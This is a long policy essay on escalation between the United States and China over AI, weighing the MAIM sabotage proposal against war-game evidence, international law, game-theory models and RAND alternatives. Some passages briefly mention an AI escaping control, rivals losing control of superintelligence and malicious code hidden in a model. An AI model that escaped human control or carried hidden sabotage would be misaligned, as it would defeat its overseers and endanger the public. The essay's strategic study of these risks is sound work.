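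Officials and experts have been even more reluctant than the public to respond to cyberattacks with force, at least in war games. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider studied six games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 participants. Players knew who had attacked them. Some of the cyberattacks did enormous damage, including effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. No team playing the American side responded to them.

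The same games cast doubt on escalation ladders that place cyberattacks below missiles. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after they had begun destroying things with conventional weapons. They were also more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to use cyberattacks, and some worried that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. They took launching a cyberattack much more seriously than suffering one. In the sixth game, a leader with a great appetite for risk hacked domestic and military targets early and followed with a large conventional offensive.

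CSIS's three games, played years later, show that the restraint has limits.

| Attacker | What the hackers hit | Deaths | Certainty about who did it | Times players said "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The power grid in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 2 |
| China | A water plant in Chicago | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low | 6 |
| Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 20 |

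Players facing Iran immediately called for military strikes. Against China, one wanted to "hit them hard, in the cyber world, and nothing more", but others wondered whether Beijing would treat any attack on its infrastructure as the start of a war. As Harding acknowledges, the games varied the death toll, the certainty and the enemy's strength at once, so they cannot show which made the difference. Iran is also the only one of the three attackers without nuclear weapons, so the middle row may be weak reassurance for anyone planning to sabotage China's AI.

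A much larger set of games tested whether threats work. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe Tantalus, a game in which a player secretly chooses an action, hears any threats from the other players, and can then change the choice. This lets researchers see when a player planned an attack and then abandoned it. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones, but players made such threats far less often when they expected a cyberattack. Some of the apparent tolerance for hacking may therefore be resignation, and it might disappear if a government came to see a hacked AI project as a threat to its survival.

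### Leaders who fear superintelligence

Nearly all this evidence is about revenge. Respondents learn of a terrible attack and decide how hard to hit back. It suggests that a government whose AI project had suffered a bloodless cyberattack would face little public pressure to answer with missiles, which supports putting cyberattacks fairly low on the ladder.

A firebreak also has to restrain the attacker, but the studies provide much less evidence about this. A leader who fears a rival's superintelligence is trying to prevent a future harm, and if hacking fails to stop the project, has to decide whether to cross the firebreak anyway. Allison and colleagues come closest to studying this decision. Their respondents' preference for cyber weapons would favour restraint, but the respondents were not at risk of losing their country.

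The samples are also overwhelmingly American. In the games described in The Monkey Cage, players in the role of Chinese leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments, but they may only have been acting out what outsiders expect of such leaders. People recruited online are not cabinet members, and even experienced officials know that nobody will die if they lose a game.

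Timing could matter as much as nationality. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyberattacks relieve pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a non-lethal way to act, but become destabilising in an acute crisis. Most experience of cyberattacks between great powers comes from calm periods. A year before anyone expects superintelligence, a hacked data centre might cause a diplomatic row. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was weeks away, they could take the same hack for the first move of a war.

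### When hacking counts as force

International law judges hacking by its effects, although the public tends to see it as a separate category. The *Tallinn Manual* compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of non-cyber attacks. In 2012 the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that a cyber operation that directly caused death, injury or significant destruction would probably be a use of force. Under that test, the law would treat two attacks on the same data centre very differently if only one caused such harm.

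| Attack | Probably a use of force? |
|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model | No |
| Hackers spoil a training run worth $1 billion | Probably not, since nothing physical breaks |
| Hackers shut off the power for a day | Disputed |
| Hackers burn out thousands of chips | Yes |
| A missile hits the building | Yes |

The legal line therefore falls in the middle of the cyber rungs. Sabotage that stays below it could cause a billion dollars of harm, far more than some sabotage that crosses it.

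A use of force does not always entitle the victim to strike back in self-defence. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", a term the International Court of Justice reserved in 1986 for the gravest uses of force. The United States disagrees and claims the right to defend itself against any illegal use of force. The first *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but not on whether it was an armed attack. That question would be just as open if Chinese hackers burned out chips in Texas, though under its stated view the United States would have the right to defend itself.

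Allison and colleagues note that most lawyers still require physical effects before a cyber operation can justify self-defence, though this may be changing. The updated *Tallinn Manual* suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure could be enough. China accepts that the Charter applies in cyberspace but has resisted spelling out how its rules on force and self-defence apply there, arguing that this would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The two governments therefore have not agreed where the legal line is.

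### AI facilities and everything else

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a conflict over AI could stay "confined to the disabling of AI development programs", with help from inspections. Both countries would gain from such a rule because neither wants a dispute over one training run to spread to its ports and banks.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. A large cloud data centre may train a model, store hospital records and support military logistics all at once. If it were attacked, the victim could honestly say that the attacker had cut off hospitals or struck its armed forces, even though the attacker could honestly say it had hit an AI facility. Delaney lists this as a reason for China to hesitate, since AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. AI facilities will probably become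 harder to distinguish from other infrastructure as AI spreads through the economy.

Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering at chip factories as a method of covert sabotage, a fairly low rung on the AI ladder. But China claims Taiwan, and the United States might defend it. Taiwan's chip factories also make processors for phones and many other products, and their customers include companies with no part in the dispute. Spreading a conflict to another country is one of Schneider's examples of an effects-based threshold. A saboteur at a Taiwanese factory could cross that threshold while believing it was still near the bottom of the AI ladder.

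Even those who proposed this line do not expect states to respect it when it becomes inconvenient. They suggest that a rival could threaten assets unrelated to AI to deter a state from building a data centre too deep to bomb. States would then have reason to respect the line only while attacks on AI facilities worked.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of where those installations are. The exchanges have continued even though the two countries have fought since then. The United States and China could in principle exchange lists of data centres that serve hospitals or nuclear forces and promise to leave them alone. But the more protection the list gave, the more tempting it would be to put a training run in a listed data centre, so the promise would need to include inspections.

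### Conventional and nuclear

The line against using nuclear weapons is the only one of the five that easily passes all three tests. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, nobody could mistake the use of one for the use of an ordinary bomb, and each nuclear power has an obvious interest in the others' restraint.

The firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons still has weak spots, and some of them matter for AI. The only Chinese conventional weapons that could quickly hit a data centre deep inside the United States are long-range missiles, and an American officer tracking one on radar could not tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. China deliberately built at least one of its missiles, the DF-26, to carry either kind. It would take perhaps half an hour to learn whether the attack was conventional, and so a very large step up the ladder, or a nuclear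 strike at the top of it.

Conventional attacks can also damage nuclear forces. In June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war can hold after a serious conventional attack. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks further entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces looks inevitable. Rebecca Hersman is more worried about shared equipment, and argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that as armies use the same warning and command systems for both kinds of war, the firebreak weakens and each side has more reason to move first.

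Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested one part of this fear. They had 115 teams, with 580 players in all, each run a country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams learned that hackers might have got into their own nuclear command system, some learned that they had a way into the rival's, some learned both, and a control group learned neither. Fear of being hacked did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own hacking was more dangerous, because it encouraged campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. Teams that knew they were vulnerable sometimes handed launch authority to lower commanders or to automated systems, which raises the risk of an accident.

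That finding raises a concern about MAIM, which calls for states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. If some of those projects share networks with nuclear command, a government confident in its cyberattacks could unintentionally cross an escalation line.

The prospect of superintelligence could also make an AI project look like a nuclear threat before anyone attacks it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate. A government that believed a rival's training run could lead to this would see the run as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, even if the rival thought it was building software.

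### Washington and Beijing on controlling a conflict

American strategists tend to believe they can fight hard below a line and deter attacks above it. In its published vision, US Cyber Command complains that adversaries "operate continuously below the threshold of armed conflict" to weaken American institutions. The Defense Department says it will disrupt such hackers at their source, even when their activity falls short of armed conflict. Schneider argues that the United States wants both a low threshold, beneath which its own hacking provokes no violent reply, and a high one that deters others from hacking American infrastructure. Other governments may reasonably ask why the first rule shields Americans from retaliation but the second doesn't shield other countries' infrastructure from American hacking. She calls this the hypocrisy problem, and her remedies include an American promise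 not to be the first to launch certain kinds of cyberattack.

Chinese military writers discuss escalation under the heading of "war control". Burgess Laird, who surveyed their work for CNAS in 2017, found that advice on keeping a war limited often appears alongside advice to seize the initiative early, but the other side is likely to read early blows as escalation. The Chinese word usually translated as deterrence, *weishe*, also covers compelling an opponent to do something. A Chinese official could therefore describe a demonstration cyberattack as deterrence when an American would call it coercion.

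China and the United States differ most about nuclear war. In 2019 the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reviewed Chinese-language writings and interviewed Chinese experts. The experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, but were fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become one. Americans worried more about sliding into nuclear war by accident and were more hopeful of keeping it limited. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise, and in its 2018 nuclear policy review it said it might consider using nuclear weapons after extreme non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure. China has some reason to doubt that threat, since respondents to Kreps and Schneider's survey thought nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive.

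In a crisis over AI, Chinese leaders who trusted the nuclear firebreak might feel free to hit American data centres hard with conventional weapons, and American leaders who distrusted it might read the attack as preparation for something worse. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues more broadly that rivals have never agreed where cyberattacks, drones and precision missiles belong on the old escalation ladder, so each side is liable to misread the other's use of them.

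### Publishing the ladder in advance

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to "clarify the escalation ladder" so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. If Chinese leaders knew that Washington regarded sabotaging a training run as a limited measure with a particular purpose, they would be less likely to treat it as the start of a general attack. Everyone would also know which steps came next and could negotiate before anyone took them.

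But a stated line can look like permission for everything beneath it. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, and historians still argue about whether the speech encouraged it. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that Russia should not hack. Critics immediately complained that the list implied Russia could hack anything else.

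Some invented numbers show how the two effects compete. Suppose that, with no published ladder, a state carries out two acts of sabotage a year, and the rival has a 10% chance of misreading each as the start of something much bigger. The chance of at least one dangerous misreading in a year is 19%. Publishing the ladder cuts the risk per act to 3%, but the state feels entitled to carry out eight acts a year, which raises the yearly chance to 22%. Here, publishing the ladder reduces the yearly risk only if the state carries out six or fewer acts.

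A published ladder would also apply in both directions. If Washington announced that it considered hacking Chinese AI projects a low rung, it would have little basis for protesting when Chinese hackers did the same to an American company. The company's managers might also question why their government had agreed to treat such attacks as minor.

States can get some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. A government can announce what it will never do, such as attack a hospital's computers or a nuclear command system, without saying what it considers acceptable. It can describe the more violent rungs and leave the quieter ones vague, since a misunderstanding about a missile would do far more harm than one about a bug. And it can explain a particular act privately afterward, which avoids giving general permission for such acts. All of this requires a way for the two governments to talk.

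### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments began building one in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just held what it called the countries' first AI dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. President Xi then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News'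 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The next exchange on AI was due by the end of November.

The two governments' published statements about these talks do not appear to cover sabotage. The September announcements do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a training run ruined for unknown reasons would count as one. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of that summit, which refers to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, a phrase that fits criminals and terrorists better than intelligence agencies.

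The officials running the dialogue may also steer it towards other subjects. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, published in May 2026, cited reports that trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues for both sides, and predicted that the talks would focus on export controls and the governance of models. Trade officials meet often, which helps, but they are unlikely to know what their own country's hackers are doing inside a rival's data centres, and even less likely to have permission to discuss it.

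The closest thing to an existing rule is a voluntary United Nations norm. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, agreed that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. The norm would cover a power station next to a data centre more clearly than a model in training, and it does not cover missile attacks.

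An incident channel could still be useful without any rule. If an American training run collapsed, Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating. If an AI escaped, either side could warn the other. A Chinese denial of sabotage would prove little, but the two governments could exchange technical evidence that might point to a bug or a criminal.

However, a crisis call can help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

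## Who would have the upper hand on each rung

A government that expects to win if a crisis escalates has less reason to settle it. In AI, neither the United States nor China has escalation dominance, in Kahn's sense, over the whole ladder. Each is strong on some parts of it and weak on others.

### The United States and China compared

The last column of this table is a rough judgement about who would do better if the two countries fought on that rung alone.

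| Rung | American strengths | Chinese strengths | Upper hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Satellites, intercepted messages, China's published models | Poorly guarded American companies to spy on | China, slightly |
| Input denial | Chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services | Rare earths | United States |
| Covert sabotage | Spare computing power | Easier access | Unclear |
| Open cyberattack | Stronger cyber forces | State control of the grid | United States, slightly |
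| Military strike | Bombers, submarines, allied bases | Missiles that threaten those bases | United States at long range, China near its coast |
| Nuclear war | About 3,700 warheads | About 600 warheads | Neither |

Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones, and American spies have had particular trouble in China. Between 2010 and 2012 Chinese counter-intelligence broke up much of the CIA's network there and killed at least a dozen informants, according to The New York Times.

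The clearest case of escalation dominance is input denial, where the United States can hurt China's AI industry by publishing a rule. But American companies depend on foreign chips too. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, yet most still come from Taiwan, about 160 km from the Chinese coast. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could do this by blockading Taiwan, at the risk of a war with the United States. The American advantage therefore lasts only as long as China is willing to limit the contest to trade.

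Covert sabotage is the hardest rung to judge. China probably has better access, but the United States could more easily absorb the damage. If the American advantage in computing power is nine to one, as Parrack estimates, China would have to destroy 89% of American capacity without losing any of its own just to draw level. China might settle for less than parity. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a state losing the race might accept an exchange that "trades its rook for an opponent's queen", giving up something valuable to destroy something its rival needs more.

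Mueller also points out that good defences deter an attacker only if attacking takes resources or carries risk. Suppose hackers have a 2% chance of spoiling a project each time they try. If they can make a hundred independent attempts with few resources and little risk, their chance of succeeding at least once is 87%.

Delaney suggests that China could make the United States afraid to use an American model for military work by hiding malicious code in it, or merely by claiming to have done so. The United States could make the same claim about a Chinese model, but the tactic hurts the leading country more because it loses the use of a better model.

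In open cyber conflict, the United States probably has a small lead. The International Institute for Strategic Studies ranked it alone in the top tier of cyber powers in 2021, with China and Russia a tier below, though that ranking is now old. About 3,000 companies supply American electricity, and some defend themselves much better than others. Two state-owned companies run most of China's grid, so Beijing can order precautions quickly, but a single flaw might also affect more of the grid.

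James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same book, thinks AI-assisted hacking could make both sides more cautious. A general who suspects that hackers are inside the army's systems cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have this worry, he thinks it could be "a mild force for peace". But if only one country can find and remove the other's hackers, that country's conventional forces become much more dangerous.

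The United States would have the upper hand in an attack on data centres, because its bombers and submarines can deliver far more conventional weapons to Chinese data centres than China can deliver to American ones. But China would probably respond first by attacking American ships and bases in the western Pacific. These are already badly exposed to Chinese missiles, so the United States would be at a disadvantage in the fight that followed.

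One successful strike on the campus planned in Texas could destroy more computing power than any single strike on China, because the campus would use dozens of times as much electricity as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The United States would still have much more computing power left than China. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

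### Russia has little to lose

Russia has a very small AI industry, and sanctions make it hard to buy chips, but it is well equipped for sabotage. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in software from the American company SolarWinds that about 18,000 organisations had installed. Western officials also blame Russia for parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. Russia's nuclear stockpile is at least as large as the American one.

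Retaliation in kind is nearly useless against a state whose AI projects are worth much less. If Russia sabotaged an American training run, the United States could not do comparable harm to a Russian AI project, because Russia has none of comparable value. The United States would have to either attack something else, which would widen the conflict, or not retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope that it could either disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. As long as Chinese companies publish good models that Russians can use, Moscow is probably some way from that point. A more immediate danger is that Russia sabotages an American company and Washington blames Beijing. An agreement between the United States and China to leave each other's projects alone would not stop a Russian attack.

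### A small game, worked backwards

Comparing strengths does not show who would give way. Suppose country A has an AI project that country B fears. B can accept the project or attack it openly. If B attacks, A can halt the project or strike back. If A strikes back, B can back down or fight on. The values below are invented.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts the project | +10 | −10 |
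| B attacks and A halts | −3 | 0 |
| B attacks, A strikes back, B backs down | +6 | −12 |
| B attacks, A strikes back, B fights on | −20 | −20 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision, because whoever moves earlier has to predict it. If A has struck back, B would lose 12 by backing down or 20 by fighting, so it backs down. A can foresee this, so if attacked it would strike back and gain 6 rather than halt and lose 3. B can therefore foresee that it would lose 12 by attacking but only 10 by accepting the project. It accepts, and A gets its project without any fighting.

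Escalation dominance is supposed to keep B from taking the first step up the ladder, because each step would leave B worse off.

Suppose B comes to believe that A's project will produce a superintelligence and end B's independence. Accepting the project is then worth −30 to B, and backing down after a failed attack is worth −32. Nothing else in the table changes.

B would now rather fight, for a payoff of −20, than back down, for a payoff of −32. A can see that striking back would lead to a war, so it halts. B can attack knowing that A will halt, and so ends up with 0 instead of −30. A has the same weapons as before and a war would do the same damage, but B now wins because it is more afraid of losing.

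A could recover its advantage only by becoming much stronger. B's losses from a war would have to exceed 32, so that B would back down, or A's losses would have to fall below 3, so that A would be willing to fight.

### When A cannot tell how frightened B is

Nobody fights in either version, because each government knows the other's values. In a real crisis, A would have to guess whether B is calm or desperate. A gains 6 from striking back if B is calm but loses 20 if B is desperate. Halting loses A 3, so it is the better choice if A thinks B is more than about 35% likely to be desperate.

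B then has a reason to act desperate even when it is calm, because a successful bluff raises its payoff from −10 to 0. But A will expect some bluffing, so it may strike back even when B isn't bluffing.

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that B is desperate. In the standard solution, neither side can fully predict the other. A desperate B always attacks, a calm B attacks about a fifth of the time, and A strikes back against five attacks in six. The chance of war is then about 8%. A's average payoff is still about +6, so if having no project is worth 0 to A, the risk of war would not persuade A to give up its project in advance.

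The danger in this version comes from a poor understanding of the rival's fears, so a better count of its missiles or data centres would hardly help. For the same reason, a government cannot simply dismiss a rival's claims of desperation as bluff, even though the rival has strong reason to exaggerate.

### Jervis's criticism of escalation dominance

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar argument about nuclear powers in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (Jervis, 1979). Once both sides could destroy each other's cities, he argued, military superiority no longer guaranteed victory. He mostly defended the school of American strategy which held that the United States needed only a force that could certainly destroy Soviet cities, even after absorbing a first strike. The opposing school wanted forces for many kinds of limited nuclear fighting.

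The criticism applies to dominance on a single rung. A state that is losing a limited battle can refuse to give way, because more fighting might lead to nuclear war by accident or in anger. The winning state faces the same danger and may hesitate to use its advantage. The fight becomes Kahn's competition in risk-taking, which favours the side that cares more about what is at stake.

Jervis later wrote that the more historians learned about the Cuban missile crisis, the more it looked like a compromise rather than an American victory. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but Kennedy still gave up the missiles in Turkey.

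Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win even if it cares less about the prize. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but no country can safely invade it. The United States has not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons, despite having a vastly larger arsenal.

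Matthew Kroenig thinks nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis by making it more willing to run risks. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, he examined 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The sample is small, and some of the pairings come from the same crisis, but it is a better test than arguing from the Cuban missile crisis alone.

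The game is consistent with both findings. If A lost 12 from a war instead of 20, it would be willing to strike back as long as it thought the chance that B was desperate was below 50%, instead of below 35%. Greater strength therefore makes A more willing to strike back when it is unsure about B, but makes no difference when A knows that B is desperate, which is the case MAIM's supporters have in mind.

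Later writers have questioned whether nuclear weapons changed politics as much as Jervis believed, because governments with secure arsenals kept competing for advantage. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews their books and finds that some of their evidence supports Jervis's view that fear of a war escalating by accident still discourages states from fighting. Where that fear lasts, war is likely to remain rare.

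American officials may find this hard to accept. War on the Rocks quotes the strategist Elbridge Colby as saying that after the Cold War American planners became "accustomed to escalation dominance", having mostly faced much weaker opponents. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* argues that a force able to survive an attack and retaliate is enough for deterrence, and that building more signals an intention to attack. In the game, such a signal would push B towards its more frightened set of values.

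### Whether the fear is justified

The game's result depends on B's belief that a rival's superintelligence would be worse than a war. Fearon thinks that belief is probably wrong for a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. The AI's owner could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only with a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed the whole arsenal.

He doubts that superintelligence could provide a reliable first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and even a brilliant AI could not calculate the odds with much confidence. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, a desperate country could still smuggle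 a bomb into a port.

Delaney distinguishes a "decisive" advantage, which would let the United States achieve its aims against any opponent, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. If some Chinese warheads would survive, America might have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and overthrowing the Chinese government might not be worth the risk to American cities.

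This is a good argument against panic, but it addresses only part of the fear. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Knowing that its own submarines are safe would not reassure a government that fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligence. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that non-nuclear technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which would give states a reason to strike early, but adds that the same technologies might help restore the balance.

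Leaders act on what they believe, so Mueller advises a country that is ahead in AI and has a nervous rival not to exaggerate what the technology will do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has limited influence over such claims, since AI companies attract investment by promising enormous changes.

### If sabotage only causes delay

In the game, A can only halt or hit back after an attack. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, expects a developer to repair the damage and carry on, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This makes MAIM more dangerous, because strategists generally consider threats of punishment less stable than threats of denial.

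Suppose the game also lets A repair its project after B's attack. If A does so and B then does nothing more, the result is worth +8 to A and −28 to a desperate B, so the sabotage has improved B's position by only 2. To make A halt, B has to threaten to reduce A's payoff by more than 11 from +8, because halting would give A −3.

A desperate B could stop A by threatening war, and the threat would be believable because B prefers war (−20) to letting A continue (−28). But A would then be stopping almost entirely because of that threat, and the sabotage would serve mainly as a warning. A calm B would not go to war over the project, so A would ignore its sabotage and continue.

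Abecassis suggests that a government might also carry on because it hesitates to restrain the private companies that do most of the work, for fear of hurting its own chance of winning. He doubts the balance would be stable, since China wants to catch up and the United States wants to stay ahead.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives a probability for each of the three premises of his argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, partly because he expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better in the coming years. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that they will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The reasons to attack seem strong to him, but he thinks a cautious bureaucracy would find it hard to start. If China does attack, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying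 these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

The same figures also show how MAIM could fail.

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

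The third row is the most alarming. If China carries out a serious attack, by Delaney's numbers there is a 40% chance that the United States will refuse to give way, and a refusal could lead to war.

These are one researcher's guesses, and because they are multiplied together, small changes to each one matter. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The chances would also change with events. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

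### Root's models of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper by Philip Root, also treats the race as a game between the United States and China. In its first model, the two countries choose once, at the same time. The economy grows fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These invented payoffs have the same structure, with the American payoff first.

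| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. He finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. The threat of punishment may be weak in a race that one side expects to win for good.

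Root's last model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or terrorists getting hold of it, which could make it worthwhile to cooperate against the spread of AI. Suppose that any sabotage raises the shared danger and takes another 2 from each country in the table above. A country whose rival cooperates now gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by sabotaging. But if it expects sabotage, it still does better to sabotage, losing 1 instead of 2. The two countries can now cooperate, but only if each government trusts the other to do so.

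Abecassis asks why, if mutual sabotage is the natural result, states have not yet visibly gone beyond export controls to stop each other's progress. They may be sabotaging in secret, or they may not yet believe that the stakes are high enough. A game in which each side moves only once also leaves out retaliation, which is probably the main deterrent.

### What players do in AI-race games

People who play out these crises in simulations tend to become more aggressive when they are losing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that usually has four teams playing rival governments and technology companies. Its developers drew lessons from 43 games over about four years. The companies usually started racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used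 military action to stop the leader from deploying a powerful AI.

The developers also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. In the games Abecassis has seen, mutual sabotage also slowed AI without stopping it.

In exercises run by RAND, players advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises about rival American and Chinese projects. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage urged more aggressive responses.

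That fits the small game, in which B becomes dangerous because of what it expects to lose. But an exercise's designers decide how powerful AI will be in it, and players who expect a race may act as though they are in one. So these exercises are better evidence that this kind of escalation can happen than of how often it would.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM soon after Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed it. They objected that it lacked a clear red line, and that a country might reach superintelligence before its rival could act and then prevent the rival's attack. They also feared each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

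Mazarr has since proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to cripple by spreading out and protecting its data centres and by preparing its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks.

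Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to do so. He wants AI powers to be able to retaliate whatever happens, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. His plan depends on superintelligence emerging in many steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. He concedes that leaders who expect such a moment might still attack.

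Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Another RAND paper argues that a resilient country could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later, if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

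In the small game, resilience reduces what B can gain by attacking, and reassurance makes B less afraid of A's project. Reassurance only has to reduce B's loss from backing down to less than the 20 it would lose in a war, at which point B is no longer willing to fight. But A cannot prove it will keep its promises once it has superintelligence, and Mazarr accepts that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

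Mueller points out that the two parts of the strategy can also conflict, because a country cannot both protect its AI projects as well as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. The United States would find it hard to leave its projects vulnerable on purpose anyway, since its AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, and has many duplicate parts.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

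Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply in September 2025, before the fuller versions of the RAND alternative appeared. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think the proposal makes these attacks less likely by adding talks, agreed steps and inspections to a rivalry that would otherwise have none.

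They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. They see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act, and a threat to disrupt it as self-defence. This argument seems fair if a government really is making such a bid. It is less convincing when the country's companies are building products that might someday give it such dominance, since the rival would be judging both their intentions and their chances of success.

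Their best argument against relying on restraint is that worried governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. If a rival can credibly threaten to disrupt a project, the project's owner has a reason to negotiate, and the rival can still act if the talks fail. The promises Mazarr proposes can't be enforced in a comparable way, although retaliation might deter a country from breaking its promise not to attack.

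They expect a secretive race in heavily protected data centres to cause panic. Mazarr expects the same protection to prevent panic by removing any hope of a successful first strike. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the country protecting its projects is ahead. If it is, its rival loses the last chance to stop it, but a trailing country threatens nobody very much by doing so.

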